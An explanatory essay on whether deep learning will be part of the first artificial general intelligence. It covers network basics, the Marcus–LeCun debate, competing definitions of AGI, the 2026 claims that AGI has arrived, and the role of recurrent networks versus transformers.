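# Will Deep Learning Be Part of the First Artificial General Intelligence?

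## Deep learning, recurrent networks and the origin of the question

Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. It underlies the systems that now translate text, write software and recognise images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, treats it as the foundation of general-purpose AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect deep learning to reach AGI by itself, given more computing power and refinement. Others expect it to be one part of a larger design, and a smaller group is looking for a way to build AGI without it.

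The disagreement is older than today's chatbots. In 2012, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University (NYU), argued in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". Marcus (2018) repeated the claim in *Deep Learning* after five years of rapid progress. Researchers have since argued the point at workshops, in a public debate and on social media, and forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus have made numerical forecasts on a version of the question.

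### Networks and how they learn

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a squashing function, which presses any sum, however large, into a fixed range. In symbols:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and φ is the squashing function. Suppose a neuron has inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of zero. The sum is 1.5, and the logistic function, a common choice whose output always lies between 0 and 1, turns it into about 0.82. Without a squashing function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Many newer networks use a simpler function that sets negative sums to zero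 and leaves positive sums unchanged.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers between them are called hidden layers. In a network for images, the early layers typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without programmers writing them in by hand.

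Marcus explains training with handwritten digits. The network receives an image of a 2, produces an answer, and a measure of error compares that answer with the correct label. An algorithm named back-propagation then works backwards from the output and calculates, for every weight in the network, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent uses the result to move each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

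w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

E is the error, ∂E/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight, and η sets the size of the step. After many steps over many examples, the network correctly labels most of the training images and, if training has gone well, new ones too.

"Deep" refers to the number of hidden layers in a network and, as Marcus points out, implies nothing about depth of understanding. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field's history, Schmidhuber (2014) measures depth more generally, by the length of the credit assignment path, which is the chain of possibly learnable causal links from an action to its effect.

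This criterion includes recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier state back in as input. An ordinary feedforward network treats each input separately, whereas a recurrent network reading a sentence combines each new word with a state carried over from the previous words. A recurrent network may have only one layer, but it is very deep in the sense that a correction to how it handled the first word of a hundred-word passage has to travel back through a hundred steps.

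The transformer, a design from 2017, handles sequences without such a loop. It processes the whole sequence in parallel and uses attention, which lets each position draw on the others according to a learned measure of relevance. A pronoun, for example, can draw on the noun it stands for. Most leading general-purpose models are now transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

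A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually a transformer, that developers train in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Nobody needs to label this writing, because the right answer is the fragment that comes next. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate software.

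Part of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. In 2015, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used it to train networks that played Atari video games by turning screen pixels into joystick movements, with the score as the reward. For an LLM, the action is a stretch of text, and the reward may depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to training after pretraining and to extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in initial training. Both newer methods still use layered networks with learned weights.

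### The workshop of 2016

In July 2016 AGI-16, that year's research conference on AGI, held a workshop on deep networks and AGI. Two sources worded its topic differently. The programme of BICA (2016), a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, listed it as a session on whether deep neural networks can "solve the problems" of AGI. Leslie Smith's position paper for the workshop, *Deep neural networks* (2016), gave the topic as whether they can "provide the basis" for it. A technology can provide the basis for a system without solving all of its problems, so a person could consistently answer yes to Smith's version and no to the other.

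Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, noticed from the abstracts that the speakers were all on the same side, and proposed to argue the other. He began by conceding that he saw little difference between plain feedforward networks and those of the 1990s. Deep versions had failed then because computers were slow and because the error barely changed over large regions of possible weights, leaving gradient descent almost no slope to follow. Later techniques had eased the difficulty. Smith still did not believe that feedforward networks could solve the problems of AGI, though he granted that they could be "useful system components".

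His case for deep networks rested on the other kinds of system the term could cover. He first argued that any system acting in a changing world has to turn changing inputs into changing outputs, which requires recurrence or some other way of retaining past information. He also thought that an AGI needs some form of embodiment, since it has to behave in some domain. He connected this to the brittleness of image networks, which he suspected came mainly from lacking the preprocessing that biological senses perform before signals reach the cortex.

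Artificial neurons could also be more complex. Real neurons communicate partly through chemicals that diffuse and alter connections some distance away, and Smith left open how much of this complexity intelligence requires. Lastly, he suggested making networks wide as well as deep. He cited networks that spread a few inputs over a very large number of randomly connected neurons, and evidence that the granule cells of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in the fine timing of movement, may do something similar.

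Smith called deep networks with these additions "the only show in town", but only for an animal-like AGI, one able to survive and thrive in unpredictable situations. He argued that no other technique held promise of robustness for this purpose. Logic and reasoning, in his view, could be structures inside the network rather than competitors to it. He argued that the human brain is a deep neural network in the extended sense and can also be considered a reasoning device.

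The brain is the strongest part of this argument. If the term covers any system with many interconnected neurons, whatever its complexity, then brains show that some deep neural network can produce general intelligence. But they do not show that the networks engineers train by gradient descent can produce it, or that any system that does must include them. Smith's conclusion therefore depends heavily on a broad definition, and a reader who limits deep learning to current engineering practice could accept almost every step of his paper and still doubt the claim in its title.

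Other participants were closer to a middle position than the workshop's framing suggests. Brandon Rohrer argued the opposing case in *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, but Cosmo Harrigan (2016), in *Deep learning for AGI*, expected more hybrid models, with systems for planning and reasoning that include components from deep learning. Harrigan also preferred an extremely general definition, based on credit assignment paths.

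### What Marcus and LeCun agreed on

The best-known exchange took place at NYU on 5 October 2017, between Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at both NYU and Facebook. The philosopher David Chalmers moderated. In its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness presented the event as a nature–nurture debate about machines, with LeCun on the side of general learning mechanisms.

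Marcus opened with a list of things on which the two men agreed. By his account, Marcus, in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, he had sent the list to LeCun earlier that day and LeCun had quickly confirmed it. Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, give all seven points, which in substance are these:

- AI is still in its infancy.
- Machine learning is necessary for reaching strong AI, which Hanssen and Nichele use as another name for AGI.
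- Among the techniques of machine learning, deep learning is a powerful one.
- Cognition takes more than deep learning alone.
- Model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from reward without building a model of its surroundings, is not the answer either.
- AI systems still need better internal forward models, that is, models that predict what will happen next.
- Commonsense reasoning remains fundamentally unsolved.

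The list is often useful for correcting the impression, left by later quarrels, that the two men agreed on nothing. It dates from October 2017, when the transformer was a few months old and no LLM of the present kind existed, so the remarks on infancy and common sense describe that year's systems and are not evidence about those of 2026.

In the seven points, Marcus and LeCun clearly reject the idea that deep learning is sufficient for AGI, but they don't say whether it is necessary. They agree that *machine learning* is necessary and that deep learning is a powerful form of it, but AGI might instead use another form of machine learning.

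In a November 2018 post reproduced in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), LeCun observed that deep learning existed and AGI did not, so something was obviously missing. This shows only that the deep learning of 2018 was not enough at the scale of 2018, and what was missing could in principle have been more scale. He also repeated a more specific claim, a forecast that deep learning, "defined as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be part of the solution. His wording was stronger by 2022, when he called current deep-learning models "necessary but not sufficient", as quoted in Marcus's *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*.

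Marcus's position was less committed. His 2018 appraisal set out ten concerns and concluded that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" on the way to AGI, and that it should be kept as "one tool among many". Yet he also allowed in that paper that deep learning might persist, change into something new or disappear altogether. At NYU, he and LeCun disputed how much structure designers should build in before learning begins. Marcus (2018) recalls in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that he proposed ten candidates, among them representations of objects, causality and operations over variables, and that LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus countered that convolution, LeCun's most famous contribution, has a built-in assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves across the image.

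Marcus cited DeepMind's Go-playing programs, AlphaGo and its successors, as an example of the design he favoured. They combine deep networks with tree search, a hand-coded procedure that works through possible moves and replies. Although he was a critic of deep learning, he called it a "fundamental tool" in these systems, used within a symbolic context.

### Three claims

Three positions run through this history, and participants often slid from one to another.

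The **sufficiency claim** is that deep learning, scaled and refined, will reach AGI without another idea of comparable importance. Few of the people named so far held it in this form. *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus's essay in Noema, attributes a similar view to LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who he says hoped in the early 2010s to banish symbol manipulation entirely. Marcus is an opponent, and his description is more about what they hoped neural networks would replace than what they thought would be enough.

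The **component claim** is that deep learning will be a necessary part of the first AGI but not the whole of it. LeCun's 2018 and 2022 statements fit this claim, and Harrigan's expectation of hybrids roughly fits it too.

The remaining view is that deep learning is **dispensable**, meaning that the first AGI could do without it. One possible candidate is the SP theory of intelligence, a different framework which also has a computer model. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) uses the theory and model to offer answers to several of Marcus's concerns. If such a framework reached AGI by itself, the component claim would be false.

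Most published criticism of deep learning addresses only whether it is sufficient for AGI. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) gives five reasons why deep networks were not ready to deliver AGI, including their need for large amounts of data, their limited transfer between tasks and their vulnerability to doctored inputs. Some of these reasons may be out of date, since the paper treats GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as one of the largest networks in existence. But even if all five still held, they would show only that something has to be added or improved, and Świechowski calls deep learning a promising way towards AGI.

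Criticism of LLMs is narrower still. In a January 2026 interview, which NYU Courant (2026) summarised, LeCun warned that the industry's focus on LLMs was heading towards a dead end. The Decoder reports that his proposed remedy is another learned system, an architecture named JEPA that learns abstract representations of the world and uses them to make predictions.

Showing that a part is not sufficient does not settle whether it is necessary, which requires separate evidence. An engine, for example, is not sufficient for an aeroplane, which also needs wings. That fact alone doesn't show whether engines are necessary for flight, since airliners need them and gliders do not.

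The same holds when the claims carry probabilities. For illustration, someone might treat them as three exclusive accounts of how the first AGI comes about and assign 30% to sufficiency, 50% to the component claim and 20% to dispensability. The probability that deep learning is part of the first AGI is then 80%, the sum of the first two figures. If a discovery rules out sufficiency and is equally likely under the other two accounts, the remaining 70% is rescaled to 100%, so the component claim rises from 50% to about 71% and dispensability from 20% to about 29%.

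Completely refuting one of the three claims lowers the probability that deep learning plays a part only modestly, from 80% to about 71%, because the discarded 30 points had counted towards the 80%. The odds between the component claim and dispensability remain at five to two, and only evidence that is more likely under one than the other can shift them. Such evidence could be a system without neural networks that begins to match the best networks across many kinds of task, or a hybrid that loses almost nothing when its builders remove the network.

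## Wording the question so that it can be settled

The forecast can't be settled unless it defines "AGI", "deep learning" and "part of". Without those definitions, two people could agree on every fact about a new machine and still disagree about whether deep learning was part of the first AGI. One of them might think an earlier system was already AGI. They might also disagree about what counts as deep learning, or about how much of it a system must use before deep learning counts as part of it.

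### What counts as AGI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, sets one of the highest standards for AGI. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the creativity that produced general relativity and Mozart's music. He would add physical intelligence, which people show in sport. When Kantrowitz suggested that this was superintelligence, Hassabis replied that individual humans have done such things. No individual has done all of them, though, so his standard is closer to the best of humanity than to any one person.

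The forecasting platform Metaculus has used lists of tests to settle such questions. One older list requires a single unified software system that can do several things a typical college-educated person finds easy. The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with people and a machine and try to pick out the machine. It must also score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone does not give the answer.

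A later Metaculus question includes one harder test, a conversation of at least two hours in which the judges and the human participants all know how current AI systems tend to fail and try in good faith to expose the machine. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. In a much shorter test, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people who talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, took the AI for the human 73% of the time. We can infer little from that result about how the model would do against experts with two hours to question it.

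Other definitions are based on the work an AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, requires an AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The difference between "every" and "most" could change the date of AGI by years, since a single occupation where AI falls short is enough to delay it under the institute's standard. The Charter, however, does not exclude physical work.

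*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure AGI. Its 33 authors include Marcus and Bengio. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth ten percentage points, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. The framework leaves out physical skill and specialised professional knowledge.

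| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage of new experiences. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute this to weights that stay frozen after training. For their own forecast, they set a slightly lower threshold for AGI, a score above 95%. A system could therefore qualify with 96% while lacking nearly half of one domain.

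The 57% figure is now old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its scores from the 2025 table. The figure does not measure the models that companies released in late 2026, and those models' scores may not be close to 100%.

The total also depends on how one combines the domains. Adding them up lets a strength make up for a weakness, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this. Its alternative uses the generalised mean, in which x₁ to x₁₀ are the domain scores as fractions and p controls how far strengths can compensate:

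M(p) = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains lower the result more, and as p approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain scores zero. Combining the results over a range of values of p gives GPT-5 about 24%, less than half of its original score, even though the model is the same.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, points out that human psychology fixes the broad domains, but researchers still choose the weights, the adapted tests and the rule for combining the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't state whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. If it is, a system that never acted on its own initiative could score 100% and still fall short of the autonomy that OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI.

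The definition affects the forecast because it determines which system qualifies first. With a low bar, today's LLMs are the leading candidates, and other designs have almost no time to overtake them. Hassabis's bar leaves more time for an unfamiliar design to emerge. If AGI means matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks, the ten-domain definition fits most closely, and "nearly all" allows a total slightly below 100%.

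### Where deep learning ends

LeCun's 2018 definition, "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would exclude a many-layered network that learned without gradients. Smith used the term much more broadly and included the brain. He also quoted AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's definition, which requires several layers of adaptive units, with the higher units recognising patterns in the output of the lower ones, but does not name a training method.

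A workable definition lies between LeCun's and Smith's. A system contains deep learning if it contains an artificial neural network with several layers of adjustable connections that got their useful values from training on data or experience. Gradient descent is the usual training method, but it isn't required.

**Spiking networks** can meet this description. Their neurons send brief pulses, as biological neurons do, and encode information in which neurons fire and when. Because a neuron either fires or does not, its output jumps, and gradient descent has no useful slope to follow. Engineers often replace the jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the slope, then train the network as usual. Smith thought it unreasonable to say that a network that uses pulses cannot be a deep neural network, and he was right, provided that the network has layers and learns.

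Networks trained **without backpropagation** are a harder case, but they should also count as deep learning. A local learning rule, for example, changes each connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, sometimes together with a signal of overall success, and sends no error back through the layers. If these networks didn't count, a laboratory that found a better way to train a transformer without backpropagation would have abandoned deep learning while keeping the same architecture. A forecaster who prefers LeCun's wording can reasonably disagree, but should say so beforehand.

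Reservoir networks, the wide and randomly connected kind that Smith cited, keep their random connections fixed, and training usually adjusts only the output layer. A reservoir with one trained layer is a neural network that learns, but it is not deep learning.

Whether **evolved networks** count as deep learning depends on what evolves. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and repeats. If it finds the weights of a many-layered network this way, the result is deep learning in the broad sense, though not in LeCun's. If evolution chooses only the arrangement of layers and gradient descent then sets the weights, the result is ordinary deep learning. If the candidates are computer programs without neurons, the result is not deep learning, even if an LLM suggested the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Hassabis mentioned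 to Kantrowitz, combines LLMs with evolutionary methods in roughly this way.

An emulated brain, a computer simulation of a scanned brain, also doesn't count as deep learning. Its connections reflect learning, but a living person did the learning and engineers copied the results. If the copy counted as deep learning, the original brain would have to count too, and the question would be close to asking whether intelligence can exist in neurons.

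### Presence, removal and share of the work

The loosest test of "part of" is **presence**, which requires only that a deep network run inside the finished system while the system performs the tasks that qualify it as an AGI. Presence is easy to check, but even an otherwise symbolic machine that used a deep network only to recognise speech would pass.

In the **removal test**, builders take the deep networks out of an AGI and check whether it still qualifies as one. They should remove all the networks together, because if two do the same job, removing either one alone would appear harmless. They should also be free to put in the best existing substitute that is not a deep network. Otherwise, any component would seem essential if everything else happened to be connected to it.

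Testing what happens when the network is removed fits the component claim better than checking that it is present, because the claim is about a necessary part. However, the removal test shows only that one machine needs its network. Another design might reach AGI without one, so a single successful hybrid could settle what the *first* AGI contained but not what every AGI must contain.

The removal test also doesn't directly measure each part's **share of the work**. Suppose a hybrid scores 100 points on a set of tasks. Its network alone scores 60, its symbolic part alone scores 10, and with neither it scores 0. Removing the network lowers the score by 90 points, and removing the symbolic part lowers it by 40. These losses add up to 130 points, more than the full score, because both include the 30 points that the parts gain by working together.

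The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit without this double counting. It averages what each part contributes over every order in which the parts can be added. The network contributes 60 if it is added first and 90 if second, so its share is 75. The symbolic part contributes 10 if first and 40 if second, so its share is 25. The two shares add up to 100, although they still depend on the tasks in the battery.

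The share of an AGI's performance that comes from deep learning matters most for the phrase "based on". Barnett used this phrase in the Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Windscreen wipers are part of a car, but nobody would say that the car is based on them. An AGI based on deep learning should owe more than half of its performance to deep networks, as a sensible minimum. Any such system also has deep learning as a part, so a consistent forecaster gives "part of" a probability at least as high as "based on".

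Hassabis's prediction mixes the two ideas. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models, the broadly trained networks behind today's chatbots, would be "the key component" of the final AGI systems. He said the only debate was whether they would be the only one. A key component should pass the removal test, but the phrase leaves open how much of the system's work it has to do.

Four hypothetical first AGIs show where the tests give different answers. The first is an LLM that uses a calculator, a search engine and other software. The second reasons with explicit symbols and rules but uses a deep network for vision. The third is an emulated brain. An LLM designed the fourth, which contains no neural networks.

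| Imagined first AGI | Presence | Removal | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with tools | Passes | Passes, as nothing else can interpret the task or choose a tool | Most |
| Symbolic reasoner with neural vision | Passes | Depends on whether AGI requires sight | Small |
| Emulated brain | Fails, unless "deep learning" covers brains | Fails, with the same exception | None, or all under the exception |
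| Non-neural system designed by an LLM | Fails | Fails | None |

Whether the symbolic reasoner needs deep learning to qualify as AGI depends on the definition. Under the ten-domain framework, removing its vision network would lower its score by up to ten points for visual processing and some more for working memory and speed, so it would no longer qualify unless a conventional vision program could replace the network. In a two-hour, text-only Turing test, it might do just as well without the network.

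The most awkward case is an AGI that an LLM designed but that doesn't use deep learning itself, even though deep learning may have been indispensable to its invention. "Part of the first AGI" most naturally refers to what is in the machine, so the answer in this case is no. Whether deep learning research led to AGI is a different question, to which the answer would be yes, and it deserves a separate forecast.

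### Claims that AGI has already arrived

If AGI already exists, the question is about the past. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that it already existed. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas considers language a special task because predicting text well requires wide knowledge of the world and makes an unlimited range of requests possible. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so he counts a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first LLMs as general though barely articulate.

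In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made a fuller case in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

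They argue that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, at different levels and with different weaknesses, so a machine should not have to be perfect or excel at everything to qualify. They accept that LLMs do not form independent goals, but deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They also object to sceptics who add a new requirement after each success. They conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

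In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this redefines the term. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that good test results are weak evidence of it. They add that similar answers can come from different processes. In one comparison, LLMs often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was, but stayed confident where there was little evidence and people withheld judgment.

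The last point shows that LLMs can misjudge their own uncertainty, but not that a different process cannot be intelligent. The critics' complaint about reliability in new situations is stronger, because nearly every definition of AGI requires such reliability. But their evidence about what LLMs could not do dates from early 2026 at the latest, so it does not establish what later models can or cannot do. The two sides also disagree about how capable an AGI must be. Chen and colleagues require a profile of abilities within the human range, while their critics require reliable performance almost everywhere.

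Business leaders have made the same claim with less argument. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. Fridman had proposed a test: whether an AI could start a technology company that came to be worth $1 billion. Huang noted that the company would not have to keep that value.

The larger dispute began on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials. Three days after the launch, Huang posted that AGI had arrived. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that he had sold the chips that trained Astra and was replying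 to the head of the company that built OpenAI's campus.

Marcus replied that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a research firm, nevertheless agreed with Huang's conclusion. It judged that Astra just met the criteria it had published in August 2025, which cover learning, collaboration and building software tools. Publishing criteria in advance is good practice, but these are undemanding. The first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, and by Forrester's own assessment Astra's learning ends with the session. A system could meet that standard without matching people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

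AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades and found that many of them had not been tried on the model. It also warned against crediting Astra with a proposed mathematical proof that a different OpenAI model had produced. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is an AGI, and rightly adds that the lack of a test result does not mean Astra failed the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize, the foundation behind a set of puzzles on which Astra did exceptionally well, said the result was no proof of AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could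 do but Astra could not.

Newer models have not ended the argument. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by a limited definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concluded that it "almost" qualified, but still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. On 22 November Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, he named no model, and LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the company's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, but did not claim that AGI had arrived, according to ETV Bharat's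 *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

Anyone who accepts one of the claims about LLMs must also accept that deep learning will be part of the first AGI. Astra, Fable 5.2 and the LLMs that Chen and colleagues discuss are all large trained networks, and none of them could do anything relevant to the dispute without its network. Accepting the claim would not by itself show that deep learning is sufficient for AGI, because these systems also use search engines, code and other conventional software.

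Someone unsure whether an existing LLM already counts as AGI can include that doubt in their forecast. Suppose they give a 20% chance that one meets their definition, and an 80% chance that deep learning will be part of the first AGI if none does. Their overall probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 84%. The calculation works only if both figures use the same definition. Someone who accepts Forrester's "barely competent" AGI cannot carry that certainty over to a forecast about the AGI Hassabis describes.

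## Judging whether AGI needs recurrence

Smith's 2016 case for deep networks depended partly on the need for recurrence or some other way of retaining past information. That broad requirement is hard to dispute, but it is less clear whether AGI needs a recurrent *network* or could use another kind of loop. The standard transformer, the basis of most leading LLMs, has no internal loop. If AGI needs one, these models lack an essential part, though that part would also be deep learning.

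### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network follows one rule at every step:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here t counts the steps, and xₜ is the input at step t, such as a word encoded as a list of numbers. The network's state, hₜ, is another list of numbers. W is a table of weights that determines how the previous state, hₜ₋₁, affects the new one, and U is a similar table for the input. The squashing function f acts on each number in the result. W and U stay the same at every step, so the network can process a sequence of any length with a fixed number of weights.

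Suppose the state is a single number, W is 0.5, U is 1 and f leaves the sum unchanged. If the starting state is zero, inputs of 1, 0 and 0 produce states of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The third state still contains the first input at a quarter of its original strength.

Training has a similar problem in reverse. Backpropagation sends an error signal back through the same steps and multiplies it at each one by a factor that depends on W and the slope of f. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network learns almost nothing about how it should have treated the first word of a hundred-word passage. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold and the weights change erratically. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) dates the discovery of this problem to work in Schmidhuber's laboratory in 1991.

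Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that Schmidhuber developed with Sepp Hochreiter, eases the problem with a memory cell:

cₜ = aₜcₜ₋₁ + bₜgₜ

The cell's content is cₜ, and gₜ is new material that it might store. The gates aₜ and bₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and its previous state. They set how much old content to keep and how much new material to add. A third gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network can read. If aₜ stays at 0.999, about 90% of a stored value survives 100 steps, and so does about 90% of the error signal that travels back through the cell. If aₜ falls to zero, the cell loses its old content. The network learns during training when to keep content and when to clear it. This design made recurrent networks practical, although even at 0.999 less than 1% of a stored value remains after 5,000 steps. By 2015,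 according to Schmidhuber, LSTMs had won handwriting contests and improved Google's speech recognition for over a billion smartphone users.

### Being able to represent a computation

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a finite number of neurons and rational-number weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Given enough time, such a network can carry out any computation that a computer can. Schmidhuber therefore treats a recurrent network's weights as its program.

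The proof requires unlimited precision because the network stores the simulated machine's memory in the digits of its neurons' activations, and a longer memory needs more digits. Real networks usually have 16 or 32 bits per number, so they cannot store an unlimited memory this way.

The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them. Over long spans, the gradient may be too close to zero for gradient descent to work well. Schmidhuber found that evolutionary algorithms could instead train recurrent networks with a few hundred or a few thousand weights, but that there were far too many possible programs to search when networks had to learn from video. His group evolved a network with over a million weights only by searching for a compressed description of it.

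An old home computer with unlimited memory would also be universal, but nobody would conclude that it was close to AGI. The theorem counters the objection that recurrent networks cannot express some computation that intelligence requires. It gives no reason to expect that training recurrent networks will produce intelligence, or that a different system with a loop could not achieve it.

### One network to predict and another to act

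Schmidhuber, a leading advocate of recurrent networks, did not expect an ordinary one to be enough for AGI. His 2015 design pairs a large recurrent network, M, with a smaller network, C. M models the world by learning to predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. C chooses actions and learns from reward.

C and M train in turns. While M's weights stay fixed, C acts in the world and learns to earn more reward. Then M retrains on the record of experience, including what C has just added, in what Schmidhuber calls a "sleep phase". His earlier systems, from 1990, could use M to simulate possible futures one time step at a time. The 2015 version lets C send signals into M and read the resulting activity, so C can learn which of M's knowledge is useful and ignore irrelevant detail. For example, if M had learned from videos of people putting toys into boxes,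 C might use M's representation of hand movements to control a robot arm, even though the arm moved differently from a human hand.

Recurrence is only one part of this early design, which also requires reinforcement learning, a stored history and a controller that need not be recurrent. In one of the simplest versions, the controller (C) has no memory of its own and relies on that of the world model (M). Schmidhuber left experimental results to later papers, so his report provides no experimental evidence that the design could lead to general intelligence.

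### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

Recurrent networks are slow to train on long texts. The state after the thousandth word depends on the state after the 999th, so the calculations must follow one another however many processors are available. A transformer can process all the words in parallel during training, because the whole text is already available. This suits graphics processors, which perform thousands of similar calculations at once. Attention also lets the error signal pass directly between distant words instead of through a thousand updates.

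These advantages come with drawbacks. Attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps of calculation it can perform before producing an output.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates this limit with five balls. A text lists a series of swaps, such as balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, and the task is to work out where ball 5 ends up. A recurrent network can do this with one layer, because its state can represent which of the 120 possible arrangements the balls are in and change with each swap. A transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the list. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number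 of layers can solve the problem in a single pass for lists of every length.

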